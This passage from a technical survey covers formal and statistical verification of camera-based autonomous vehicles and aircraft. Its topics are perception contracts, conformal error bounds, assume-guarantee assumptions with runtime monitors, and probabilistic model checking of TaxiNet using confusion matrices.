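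They considered positions within 1.2 m of the lane centre and headings within 15°, and divided these states into cells of, for example, 0.3 m by 3°. For each cell, they collected at least 300 simulated images from roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn. They then fitted a linear formula, Az + b, that predicts the network's estimate from the true distance and heading error, z. This prediction is the centre of M(s). It can differ from z, so the contract allows for a network that consistently places the car too far to the left.

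The data do not determine how far the estimate may stray from this centre. Instead, an optimisation program searches for the nearest harmful estimate:

r = smallest ‖ẑ − (Az + b)‖ over all states in the cell and all estimates ẑ after which the next state breaks the requirement

With a radius just below r, M(s) contains no harmful estimate, so the contract is correct by construction. Hsieh and colleagues also checked this with CBMC, a tool that analyses C programs, to make sure the proof holds for the controller's code as well as its equations. The two can differ because code often computes an arctangent with a special function that avoids dividing by zero.

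LaneNet's estimates on test images fell inside the contract much more often in some states than in others. With the finest cells, more than 90% of the estimates conformed in several cells, but hardly any did across a band of states.

This band arises because Hsieh and colleagues required a combined measure of distance and heading error never to increase from one step to the next, which is stricter than requiring the car to stay in its lane. In the invented example with k = 0.5, this means |x| must never increase. At x = 1 m, any estimate between 0 and 4 m meets the requirement, but at x = 5 cm, the estimate must be between 0 and 20 cm. The permitted range shrinks to zero width as the vehicle approaches the centreline, so no camera is accurate enough to meet the requirement all the way in.

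Hsieh and colleagues consider the failure at the lane centre less of a problem, because the car is already where it should be. But the band also includes states in which the car is well off centre and already heading back at the correct angle. Hsieh and colleagues suggest looking for a better requirement. In the invented example, it would be enough to let |x| increase as long as it stays below 0.83 m.

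The contracts fit better when the cells were smaller and when testing was limited to two-lane roads. Hsieh and colleagues found much the same pattern for a farm robot that drives between crop rows and must stay within 22.8 cm of the middle.

A later method by Astorga and colleagues (2023) also synthesises contracts from data. Mitra and colleagues describe both methods as optimisation problems that maximise conformance with the collected data, with correctness as a fixed condition. The contract can be a logical formula or a decision tree instead of a set of balls around a centre. It can then contain rules such as "more than 1 m from the centre, allow an error of 0.9 m; otherwise allow 0.5 m".

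Even in a cell with 90% conformance, one estimate in ten falls outside the proof. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating the percentage as a probability that the vehicle is safe. They drew their test images evenly from each cell and environment, but a car on the road spends much more time in some states than in others.

### Searching for safe lighting conditions

If no contract is both correct and close to what the network does, the conditions may be too varied. Li and colleagues therefore search for a contract and a set of safe conditions together. Their main case is an aircraft landing by camera. A network finds known points on the runway in the image, and a classical algorithm calculates the aircraft's position and orientation from them. During its approach, the aircraft must stay inside a series of boxes that shrink towards the runway.

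They varied the brightness of the ambient light from 0.2 to 1.2 in the simulator's units and the angle of the sun from −0.1 to 0.6 radians. The algorithm starts with all these conditions and proceeds as follows:

1. It samples states and lighting conditions, runs the real perception software on the simulated images, and fits a contract. One regression gives the centre of M(s), and another gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the estimates.
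2. It puts the contract in place of perception and computes the reachable set with a tool called Verse.
3. If the reachable set stays inside the boxes, the search ends with a correct contract and a set of lighting conditions.
4. If the whole reachable set lies outside a box at some time, every run that keeps to the contract breaks the requirement. The search ends with a counterexample.
5. If the reachable set is partly outside, the algorithm splits the starting states, removes lighting conditions with large estimation errors, and returns to the first step. It always keeps one nominal condition in which the aircraft is known to land safely from at least one starting state.

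Li and colleagues prove that the search ends if certain assumptions hold. The main assumption is that the contract converges to the network's actual output as the permitted conditions shrink towards the nominal condition. They support this assumption with data in which the contracts became tighter after three and six rounds of refinement.

For a small set of starting states, the search ended after 12 rounds. It removed many of the conditions with ambient light below 0.6 or above 1.15. It also removed a region close to the nominal brightness, with ambient light between 0.95 and 1.1 and the sun at 0.25 to 0.4 radians, because glare made the runway too bright for the network to find the points. At the same sun angles but with ambient light of only 0.4 to 0.6, perception worked reliably because the sun made up for the dim surroundings. Setting separate limits for brightness and sun angle would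 have missed this interaction.

In simulation, all 30 random landings under the accepted conditions met the requirement, while 8 of 10 under the removed conditions violated it. When Li and colleagues widened the range of starting heights from 118–122 m to 100–140 m, the search returned a counterexample, and all 30 simulations from that set of states and conditions failed.

The conformance behind these results was far from complete. Li and colleagues wanted at least 90% of the estimates to lie in the contract, with 99.9% confidence. For a confidence of 1 − δ and a margin of ε between the measured share and the real one, they calculate the number of samples as

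n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With δ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 34,500 samples, and the study used 40,000. The formula assumes that the analyst fixes the contract before drawing the samples, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples, so the stated confidence is somewhat too high.

The 30 landings are better evidence because they produced new data. Of 30,000 estimates, 29,590 (98.6%) were inside the contract, which leaves an average of almost 14 per landing outside. The safety theorem covers a landing only if every estimate is inside. One of the 30 landings left the computed reachable set, although it stayed within the boxes. In simulation, a few bad estimates seemed to do little harm to this system, but the contract doesn't prove that they are harmless.

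In a second case, a drone flies through a series of gates in fog and dim light. Its perception was so sensitive that Li and colleagues lowered the target to 70%. After 23 rounds, the search found a region of safe conditions around clear, bright air. All 20 simulations inside this region succeeded, and 19 of 20 outside it failed. The drone's software combines each new image with its previous estimates, so the estimation error depends on the path flown as well as the current state. Li and colleagues allowed for this by sampling along the planned path, so the contract may not hold on a different path.

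Besides narrowing the conditions, an engineer can respond to a failed proof by using counterexamples to build the model of perception itself, as Ghosh and colleagues (2021) do. Mitra and colleagues describe the result as a variant of a perception contract, because it relates the true surroundings to what perception might report, such as a distance or a detected object. Such counterexample-guided methods generally start with a rough model and refine it only where a failed run shows that more detail is needed. An engineer can also use the relation to design a new controller that remains safe despite perception errors.

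### Conformal prediction

The main objection to all these methods is that they prove the system correct assuming perception satisfies its contract, but only test whether it does. Results on 40,000 images are little evidence about the next one unless there is a reason to expect it to resemble them. If the new and tested images are exchangeable, conformal prediction turns the test data into an error bound that holds with a chosen probability.

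Suppose engineers record 99 runs of a vehicle with known true positions and note the largest estimation error in each run. They take the 95th smallest of these 99 errors as their bound. If the next run takes place under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the runs, so the probability that it is no larger than the bound is at least 95%.

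In general, for N runs and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the error with rank

(N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

This only requires the runs to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. It assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution or how the network works.

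Tests should be counted in whole runs, because consecutive images resemble each other and 1,000 frames from one drive are not 1,000 independent tests. A bound for a single frame also gives little assurance about a run of many frames. An analyst could calculate a separate bound for each of 90 time steps and divide the permitted 5% failure probability equally among them. Each bound would then need a failure probability of 0.056%, which requires at least 1,799 runs. With exactly 1,799, each bound is the largest error seen at that step.

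*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lets the bound depend on the state instead. The method divides the states into regions and records each run's largest error in each region. With M regions, each bound may fail with probability α/M, so the chance that any fails is at most α. Verisig then computes the reachable set, assuming the errors can take any value within these bounds.

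They tested this on the hill-climbing car, with a network that estimates position from a blurred greyscale image and a controller that receives the exact speed. They used 500 of the 2,000 calibration runs to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to calculate the bounds. If the same runs were used for both, the regions would be chosen to make the errors on those runs look small, and the bounds would be too tight. The search for regions gave more weight to states that the car visits often and to early time steps, where an error has longer to grow.

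The table shows selected results for 90 steps and a probability of 95%. For scale, the car starts near −0.5 and its goal is at 0.45.

| Error bound | Largest reachable set | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for all states | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| Earlier method, bound varies with time | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Two optimised regions | 0.456 | 2,405 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
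| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 9,745 s |

A uniform error bound is needlessly loose here, as it was in the invented example. Seven well-chosen regions give a reachable set one eighth as large as the one from a uniform bound, and about half as large as the one from the time-based method. Using regions takes more computing time because, when the reachable set overlaps several of them, the verifier has to follow each part separately.

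*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by giving regions different shares of the permitted failure probability instead of equal ones. A region with occasional large errors can receive a larger share, which lowers its bound, while a smaller share raises the bound only slightly in a region with consistently small errors. The method also merges similar parts of the reachable set, which makes the set somewhat larger but saves time. Besides the hill-climbing car, the paper covers a model racing car with LiDAR, for which the regions depend on two state variables instead of one.

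Conformal prediction only partly answers the objection. A 95% guarantee allows up to one run in twenty to break the bound, which is far too many for a passenger aircraft. Guaranteeing a failure probability of one in a million would require at least 999,999 calibration runs, or almost 7 million if that probability were split into seven equal shares.

The probability is also an average over the starting states. The reachable sets in the table begin in the middle fifth of the range that Waite and colleagues used for calibration. If all the failures came from that fifth, up to a quarter of the runs starting there could exceed the bound.

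The most serious limitation is the assumption that the calibration runs match the real conditions. The runs must also use the same controller, because a different one would take the car through different states. The network's training data don't have to match the real conditions, and Waite and colleagues added blur that the network had not seen in training. They leave calibration with another controller and the step from simulation to a real vehicle to future work.

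### Using a contract while the vehicle is moving

Checking the contract during operation could allow the vehicle to stop when perception breaks it, but testing whether the estimate lies in M(s) requires the true state s, which the vehicle uses the camera to estimate. Replacing s with the estimate doesn't help. In the invented example, the check would then always pass, however wrong the estimate was. Some monitors avoid the problem by using only the sequence of estimates, including those based on assumptions derived automatically from the system.

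Another solution is to invert the contract. For a given estimate, the inverse contract contains every true state that could have produced it:

M⁻¹(ŝ) = all states s for which ŝ lies in M(s)

If the network in the invented example outputs 1 m, the true distance can be from 0.36 to 2.5 m. The range extends further above 1 m than below it because the error grows with distance. If every state in the range is safe under the intended command, the vehicle can continue; otherwise, it can act more cautiously.

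Mitra and colleagues mention an earlier system that used an inverse contract for recovery during operation. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) turns the idea into a simple rule that the vehicle should steer and brake as if it were in the riskiest state in the range. If the car ahead could be 22 to 35 m away, the controller receives 22 m. This changes the controller's input, whereas a shield blocks dangerous commands after the controller issues them.

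They prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the network conforms to the contract and if a command that is safe in one state is also safe in every less risky state. The second condition is natural for braking, because a car that can stop for an obstacle 22 m away can also stop for one at 35 m. It is less natural for steering. If the network in the invented example places the vehicle on the centreline, the vehicle could be 0.83 m to either side. Both states are equally risky, but they need opposite commands. With k = 0.5, steering the wrong way would move the vehicle from 0.83 m to 1.25 m from the centreline. Miao and colleagues measure risk by how close the car is to leaving its lane, hitting the car ahead or turning sideways, and they chose the weights by trial.

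They also learned the inverse from data instead of calculating it from a proven contract, by training a Bayesian neural network on 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. The network gives a slightly different answer each time it runs, so running it many times for one estimate produces a set of possible true states. On scenarios outside the training data, this set contained the true state 91.2% of the time.

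Miao and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated car that follows another car and keeps to its lane, using YOLOv8n to find the car ahead and LaneNet to find the lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all 54 with perfect perception, but with the real networks it was safe only in the nine with clear weather and collided or left its lane in the other 45. The correction made 33 of these 45 safe. The car took an average of 2.8% longer to finish those 33 than with perfect perception, so the correction did not make it safe by slowing it down much.

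Miao and colleagues found that in all 12 remaining failures, the true state had at some point been outside the inferred set. Nine of the 12 occurred with one of the three controllers, and none with the controller that used the simplest steering rule, although the networks, roads and weather were the same for all three. This is probably because each controller takes the car through different states. The training data came from a single safe controller, so the inferred sets may have been least reliable in states that this controller rarely reached.

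## Deriving what perception must deliver from the system requirement

Fitting a perception contract to data requires recorded estimates from a particular network. An engineer who has not yet chosen or trained a network still needs to know how large perception errors can be, and in which situations, before the vehicle becomes unsafe. The engineer can calculate this from the controller, the vehicle's dynamics and the safety requirement, without any images.

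### The assume-guarantee rule

Split the closed loop into two parts. M₁ is the controller and the dynamics, and M₂ is the camera and the perception network. Let P be the safety requirement and A an assumption about what perception does. The assume-guarantee rule is then:

if M₁ satisfies P in any system that satisfies A,

and M₂ satisfies A,

then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

The correctness and conformance of a perception contract are the two conditions of this rule. The rule works for any A. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculate the weakest assumption, which permits everything perception can do without making the vehicle unsafe. For every possible M₂,

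M₂ satisfies A exactly when M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P

If a network violates the weakest assumption, the modelled system is unsafe with that network, whereas violating an ordinary contract shows only that the proof doesn't apply.

### A road with three positions

The method describes the controller and vehicle as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states connected by arrows that are each labelled with an event. For example, a vehicle might be in one of three positions on a road (left, centre or right), and perception estimates which one. The controller steers right if the estimate is "left", goes straight if it is "centre" and steers left if it is "right". Steering moves the vehicle by one position.

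With perfect perception, the vehicle never leaves the road. Păsăreanu and colleagues check this case first, because any failure here comes from the controller or the dynamics. They then let perception return any estimate in any state:

| True position | Estimate "left" | Estimate "centre" | Estimate "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | moves to centre | stays left | leaves the road |
| Centre | moves to right | stays in centre | moves to left |
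| Right | leaves the road | stays right | moves to centre |

Perception must never report "right" when the vehicle is on the left, or "left" when it is on the right. The other seven combinations of actual and reported position are harmless, including every wrong estimate made when the vehicle is in the centre, where it has room to move to either side.

For a larger system, an algorithm finds the harmful estimates:

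1. It combines the controller and dynamics, adds an error state for any violation of P, and hides all events except true states and estimates.
2. It traces each error back to the last estimate before it. Perception can avoid giving a harmful estimate, but it cannot prevent the vehicle from moving to the position that follows.
3. It merges states that the remaining visible events cannot distinguish. A merged state counts as an error if any state in it is one.
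4. It permits all sequences that the controller and vehicle can never produce, since they do no harm.
5. It deletes the error state and every arrow into it. What remains is the weakest assumption.

### A monitor that sees only estimates

Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption A, and propose checking A during operation instead. In the talk *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu describes a monitor that puts the system into a fail-safe state if the network violates A.

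The vehicle's true position is unknown, so the monitor needs an assumption about estimates alone. The same algorithm produces one if it also hides the true states. Suppose the invented vehicle is known to start in the centre. If the first estimate is "left", the vehicle steers right and must now be on the right, so the monitor has to block a second "left". In this example, nothing is lost by hiding the true states, because the monitor can work out the position from the estimates.

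If the vehicle could start in any of the three positions, the monitor has to block "left" because the vehicle might be on the right, and "right" because it might be on the left, so it permits only "centre". A vehicle that starts on the left and correctly reports this would therefore have to stop.

If the wind could also push the vehicle sideways whenever it goes straight, even "centre" would be unsafe, and the monitor could permit nothing. If the true position were visible, perception would have to be correct only at the two edges. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that hiding events never makes the assumption more permissive, and note that it can leave the assumption empty.

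### Results for the taxiing aircraft

For TaxiNet, the simplest model divides the taxiway into three strips, with boundaries 2.7 m to either side of the centreline and outer edges at 8 m. It also divides the heading into three ranges: roughly parallel to the centreline, and more than about 12° to the left or right. This gives nine possible estimates of position and heading. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. The aircraft starts in the centre strip, parallel to the centreline, and must stay on the taxiway with a heading error of at most 35°.

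If the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and pointing right, only a left turn is safe. Three estimates produce a left turn: "right strip, pointing right", "right strip, parallel" and "centre strip, pointing right". The assumption excludes the other six. If the aircraft is in the same strip but parallel to the centreline, going straight is also safe, so six estimates are acceptable. One of them, "centre strip, parallel", is wrong but still leads to a safe action.

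The controller's command depends only on the latest estimate, so blocking an estimate has the same effect as using a shield to block the corresponding command.

The assumption that concerns only the estimates has seven states, one for each combination of strip and heading that the aircraft can reach. As in the invented example with a known start, the monitor can calculate the aircraft's state from the estimates. If the model were this accurate, the aircraft could steer without a camera.

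The model has this property because it gives exactly one next state for each state and command. For example, if the aircraft is in the right-hand strip and parallel to the centreline, a left turn always takes it into the centre strip. But the strips are more than 5 m wide, and a real aircraft might still be in the right-hand strip after the turn. A model that over-approximates the motion would have to include both outcomes. The monitor could then no longer determine the aircraft's position, and would block more estimates. The strong guarantee therefore applies only to the discrete model, and extending it to the aircraft would need a separate argument about the motion.

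Finer models soon require much more computation. On a laptop, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the assumption in 3 seconds with 51 strips and 82 seconds with 101, keeping three heading ranges throughout. With 101 strips, the controller and vehicle model had 92,709 states, although the resulting assumption had only 301. Each further variable, such as speed, multiplies the number of states, which is known as state explosion. In the worst case, merging states in step 3 can also make their number grow exponentially. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest grouping estimates that have the same effect on the controller.

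### How often the monitor would stop the aircraft

A monitor that stops the aircraft at every estimate is safe but useless. To measure permissiveness, Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability that the network violates the assumption within a given number of steps. They used PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, and estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 labelled images.

PRISM confirmed that the monitored aircraft never breaks either safety requirement in the model. But for both versions of the network tested, the probability of a violation tends towards 1 as the run gets longer, though it rises much more slowly for the more accurate version.

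One set of error rates in the paper's appendix implies a probability of about 8% that the monitor stops the aircraft within the first two estimates, and of almost 50% within the first ten. The main cause is that the network outputs "pointing left" for 30% of the images in which the aircraft is parallel to the centreline. The aircraft then turns right unnecessarily and ends up in the right-hand strip, pointing right, where only three of the nine estimates are safe.

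### Requirements for single images

The assumption concerns sequences, but most labelled data sets consist of separate images. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore also extract local requirements from the version of the assumption that includes true states. For each true state from which some estimate leads directly to an error, the algorithm lists the remaining estimates:

if the true state is s, the estimate must be one of the safe estimates for s

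A network that meets all these requirements also satisfies the assumption. The reverse need not hold, because a local requirement ignores what happened earlier.

An engineer can test a local requirement on one labelled image at a time. The test is easier to pass than the usual one, which accepts only the correct answer. For an aircraft in the right-hand strip and pointing right, the rates in the appendix imply that the network estimates both strip and heading correctly in 31% of cases but gives a safe estimate in 74%. Training could also avoid penalising the network for harmless errors, but Păsăreanu and colleagues leave this to future work. Their industrial partner already uses the local requirements to help decide what the network must do.

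The 74% figure also means that this network is far from meeting its requirement, since about one estimate in four could take the modelled aircraft off the taxiway or turn it too far. A more accurate network would do better, but no real network may be able to meet a requirement that allows no exceptions.

### Requirements that tolerate some failures

One alternative is to state how often the system may fail and calculate the error rates that perception may have. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that does this with assume-guarantee contracts, which pair assumptions about a component's inputs with guarantees about its outputs. The tool can combine the contracts of several components into one for the whole system. It can also calculate the contract for a missing component, by taking the quotient of the system contract by the contract of an existing component.

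In a small example from Incer and colleagues, a system must produce an output of at most 2i + 1 for every input i up to 1. The existing component turns i into an intermediate value x of at most 2i, if i is at most 2. The quotient requires the missing component to accept any x up to 2 and produce at most x + 1. The final output is then at most 2i + 1, as required.

The exact quotient is the least strict contract that works, but its formula can become long and may refer to variables that the missing component never receives. Pacti therefore returns a simpler contract that refers only to the component's own inputs and outputs. This contract is still sufficient for the system requirement, but may be stricter than necessary.

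For perception, Incer and colleagues consider a car that should stop at a crosswalk only if it detects a pedestrian. A classifier reports a pedestrian, another object or an empty crosswalk. Let d be the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10, and let r be the fraction of pedestrians that the classifier recognises. When a pedestrian is present, the system contract requires

probability of correct behaviour ≥ 0.99 × (1 − 0.1d)

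and the controller's contract guarantees, for r of at least 0.6,

probability of correct behaviour ≥ 1.58r − 0.622

The second bound must be at least as large as the first, so r must be at least 1.02 − 0.063d and at least 0.6. The classifier therefore has to recognise about 96% of pedestrians at d = 1 and about 71% at d = 5.

These numbers only illustrate the calculation. Even at d = 1, the system contract allows the car to behave incorrectly 11% of the time with a pedestrian on the crosswalk, and at d = 10 it requires nothing. Incer and colleagues obtained the controller's guarantee, the line 1.58r − 0.622, by calculating the probability for a sample of recognition rates and error patterns, so it holds only for the range they sampled.

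The assume-guarantee rule also has probabilistic versions. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen, 2026) illustrates one with a broadcast message. If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with probability at least 0.8, and the receiver then gets it with probability at least 0.7. An analyst can check each component separately and chain the results.

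Mertens and colleagues extend such rules to probabilities that depend on unknown parameters and to probabilities that can vary within an interval from one step to the next. They also show that the rules do not carry over directly if each uncertain probability must keep the same value whenever the system returns to a state. An analyst who knows only that an error rate lies between 2% and 5% therefore has to decide whether the rate can change during a run.

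### Contracts that can be checked on the network

*Robustness Contracts for Scalable Verification of Neural Network-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Naik and Nuzzo, 2020) introduces robustness contracts, which can describe the network's inputs and outputs without mentioning the vehicle's true state, so a network verifier can check them. An engineer writes the contract by hand. It might require that two images receive the same label if they differ by no more than a set amount. The verifier then searches for a pair of images that breaks this condition. For one class of contracts, Naik and Nuzzo give a sound and complete algorithm, which correctly determines whether each contract in that class holds.

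A proven robustness contract may still not keep the vehicle safe, because a network can give the same wrong answer for two similar images. Mitra and colleagues point out that it may be hard for a person to write a contract that is both checkable with existing tools and strong enough for safety. They describe a similar problem with a 2018 approach that looks for groups of inputs on which the network behaves predictably and proves a contract for each group. Nothing ensures that these contracts cover what the system needs.

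Pacti, conversely, derives a contract from the system requirement, but such tools cannot establish whether a learned component meets its contract, as Vin, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *ScenicProver*. Incer and colleagues suggest measuring the classifier's recognition rates on a test set. *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2023) leaves open whether there is a sound way to extend methods for testing properties to assume-guarantee contracts.

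ScenicProver lets an engineer support each contract with a proof, simulation tests or a manufacturer's guarantee, and it records which evidence supports the final claim. Vin and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated car with automatic emergency braking. The car measures the distance to the car ahead by radar, laser and camera, and uses the median of the three readings. The guaranteed bound on the radar's error holds if the car ahead is wide enough, and the bound on the laser's error holds if there is no rain or snow.

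When both conditions hold, at least two of the three readings are accurate, so the median is accurate however wrong the camera is, and the system requirement places no constraint on the camera. Vin and colleagues prove this case and run all their perception tests on the remaining cases, which gives a stronger guarantee than testing the whole system with the same amount of computation.

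## Probabilistic model checking with confusion matrices

A vehicle that relies on a camera alone cannot outvote a bad reading, so its safety depends on how often perception makes errors and in which situations. A probabilistic abstraction puts these frequencies in place of the camera and the network. For each true state s, a table α gives the probability of each estimate ŝ:

α(s, ŝ) = probability that the network outputs ŝ for a random image taken in state s

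A confusion matrix gives some estimates a low probability but, unlike a perception contract, doesn't rule any out. The analysis therefore gives the probability of an accident instead of a proof that none can happen.

### From labelled images to probabilities

An engineer can estimate α from a confusion matrix, which developers of classifiers usually compute anyway. In their case study of the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues used the full TaxiNet and the same 11,108 labelled images as in their work on assumptions. The network outputs a distance and an angle, so they first grouped these numbers into classes. They divided the taxiway into five strips, each 3.2 m wide, and the heading into the same three ranges as in that work. The counts for the heading were:

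| True heading | Estimate "left" | Estimate "parallel" | Estimate "right" | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Parallel | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the probabilities. If the aircraft is parallel to the centreline, the network gets the heading right with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675 and outputs "left" with probability 0.304. Because each row is divided by its own total, the probabilities don't depend on how many images of each heading the data set contains.

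The network's heading accuracy is 70% overall, but 96% on images where the aircraft points left and only 52% on images where it points right. Păsăreanu and colleagues think the camera's position may explain the difference.

The same calculation for position gives:

| True strip | "Far left" | "Left" | "Centre" | "Right" | "Far right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | 0.254 | 0.364 | 0.382 | 0 | 0 |
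| Left | 0.004 | 0.368 | 0.627 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Centre | 0 | 0.010 | 0.842 | 0.148 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0.001 | 0.339 | 0.658 | 0.002 |
| Far right | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.404 | 0.356 |

The network tends to place the aircraft closer to the centreline than it is, probably because most of its training images came from runs along the centreline. It outputs "centre" for 38% of the images from the far left strip, next to the edge of the taxiway. This bias matters a great deal for safety, but the network's overall accuracy for position, 62%, doesn't reveal it.

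### Markov chains and the probability of an error

To find out how these errors affect the aircraft, the analyst combines the table with the controller and the dynamics to form a Markov chain. The chain has a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state, and a probability P(s, s′) of moving from each state s to each state s′ in one step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1 and don't depend on how the system reached that state.

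Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, give a simple algorithm for building the chain. For each state, it goes through all the estimates, works out where the controller would take the vehicle after each one, and adds the probability of the estimate to that transition:

P(s, s′) = sum of α(s, ŝ) over all estimates ŝ that make the vehicle move from s to s′

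PRISM can then answer the query P=? [ F error ], the probability of ever reaching an error. Let xₖ(s) be the probability of reaching an error within k steps from state s. It is 1 in every error state. In all other states x₀(s) = 0, and

xₖ₊₁(s) = sum over all s′ of P(s, s′) × xₖ(s′)

Katz and colleagues used an image generator and a similar recursion to find the safe cells for the taxiing aircraft, but they took the largest value among the possible next cells. The Markov chain calculation averages those values, weighted by probability. One bad next cell therefore makes a cell inconclusive in Katz and colleagues' calculation, but adds only a little to the risk in the Markov chain if it is unlikely.

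The query needs a time limit to be informative. If an error is possible from every state, however unlikely, a vehicle that never stops will eventually make one with probability 1. Păsăreanu and colleagues limit the number of steps and consider a short horizon sufficient, because a separate planner divides the route into waypoints and the system only steers from one waypoint to the next.

### The first two steps by hand

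The appendix to the taxiing case study contains the complete PRISM model, which is small enough to check on paper. The aircraft starts in the centre strip, parallel to the centreline. The controller treats "far left" like "left" and "far right" like "right". The following table shows the action for each pair of estimates and the probability of that pair in the starting state:

| Position estimate | Heading "left" (0.304) | Heading "parallel" (0.675) | Heading "right" (0.021) |
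|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" (0.010) | turn right, 0.0030 | turn right, 0.0068 | go straight, 0.0002 |
| "Centre" (0.842) | turn right, 0.2560 | go straight, 0.5684 | turn left, 0.0177 |
| "Right" (0.148) | go straight, 0.0450 | turn left, 0.0999 | turn left, 0.0031 |

Each probability is the product of a position probability and a heading probability. Adding up the entries for each action gives the first step:

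- The aircraft goes straight with probability 0.614 and remains centred and parallel.
- It turns left with probability 0.121, which takes it into the left strip, pointing left.
- It turns right with probability 0.266, which takes it into the right strip, pointing right.

The 0.614 includes a 4.5% chance that the network gets both position and heading wrong and the errors cancel out.

In the model, an aircraft that already points right and turns right again exceeds the 35° limit. In the right strip, pointing right, the most likely way for this to happen is that the network outputs "centre" and "left", with probability 0.339 × 0.107 = 0.0363. Two rarer combinations raise the total to 0.0368. On the left side, the equivalent error has a probability of only 0.00004, because the network hardly ever misjudges a left heading. The probability of a heading error by the second step is therefore

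0.266 × 0.0368 + 0.121 × 0.00004 ≈ 0.0098

The aircraft needs at least three steps to leave the taxiway. The most likely path is a wrong turn to the right followed by two steps straight ahead, with probability 0.266 × 0.199 × 0.172 ≈ 0.0091. After five steps, there is a 3.3% chance that the aircraft has left the taxiway and a 4.1% chance that it has turned too far. From then on, a little over 2% of the remaining runs fail at each step, so nearly half of all runs would fail within 30 steps.

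These values depend on a simplified model of the motion, like the one used to derive the assumptions about perception. Păsăreanu and colleagues report that their industrial partner was more interested in the trends than in the exact probabilities because the system was at an early stage. The partner began retraining the network after seeing the confusion matrices.

Multiplying the position and heading probabilities is another simplification, because it assumes that the two errors in one image are independent. The same shadow could easily cause both. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a joint table for position and heading would be more precise, but it would have 15 × 15 = 225 entries to estimate from the same 11,108 images, compared with 34 in the two separate tables.

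### A guard that rejects doubtful images

A run-time guard checks each image before the controller uses the estimate. If the image fails the check, the system takes another image. After a fixed number of failures in a row, it hands control to a fail-safe mechanism, such as the pilot.

For TaxiNet, Păsăreanu and colleagues built the guard from activity in the network's last three hidden layers. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns in this activity associated with errors of more than 1 m or 5°. One pattern consists of eight conditions on the outputs of individual units. It occurred in 755 of these images, and the network made an error of that size on all 755. The conditions are quick to check because the network already calculates these outputs.

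On the 11,108 images of the case study, 82.1% passed. Among those that passed, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70.0% to 76% for heading. These gains look modest, but the guard more than halves the risk of a heading error in the first two steps, from 0.98% to 0.43%. Working through the published model with and without the guard gives the following cumulative probabilities:

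| Steps | Leaves taxiway, no guard | Leaves taxiway, guard | Turns too far, no guard | Turns too far, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| 3 | 0.91% | 0.40% | 1.71% | 0.76% |
| 4 | 2.15% | 1.05% | 2.90% | 1.26% |
| 5 | 3.32% | 1.75% | 4.14% | 1.81% |

The guard has such a large effect because it removes many of the errors that matter most. When the aircraft points right, the probability that the network estimates "left" falls from 10.7% to 4.8%. The network's accuracy for position in the right strip also falls slightly, from 65.8% to 62.8%, but this does little harm here. Neither change would be visible in a comparison of overall accuracy.

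The model allows ten failed checks in a row. If each image fails independently with probability 0.179, all ten fail with probability 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, so the guard would almost never have to call the pilot. That figure depends heavily on the ten images being independent, though the camera takes them one after another from the same spot.

### Why the size of the network doesn't matter

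PRISM calculated the probability of leaving the taxiway within 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop. The engineer runs the network once on each labelled image, as in ordinary testing, and the model checker uses only the resulting counts. A network a thousand times larger would produce confusion matrices of the same size, so the model checker would take the same time.

The engineer doesn't need the network's weights or any description of the camera either. Only the guard requires access to the network's internals.

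The computing time depends on the number of states in the Markov chain. This is rarely the bottleneck, since Badithela and colleagues note that PRISM and a similar tool, Storm, have handled chains with billions of states. A shortage of labelled images limits the method much sooner. The case study has 15 combinations of strip and heading, with about 740 images per combination on average. Spread over the grid of 16,384 cells that Katz and colleagues used, the same images would average fewer than one per cell. Small counts make the probabilities unreliable, and confidence intervals can express this uncertainty.

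### Confusion matrices for object detectors

In their main example, Badithela and colleagues apply the same method to a car that has to recognise what is in front of it. The car drives along a road of 65 cells and has to stop in cell 56 if there is a pedestrian on the sidewalk ahead. It must not stop there if the sidewalk is empty or contains another object. The car can change its speed by at most one cell per step.

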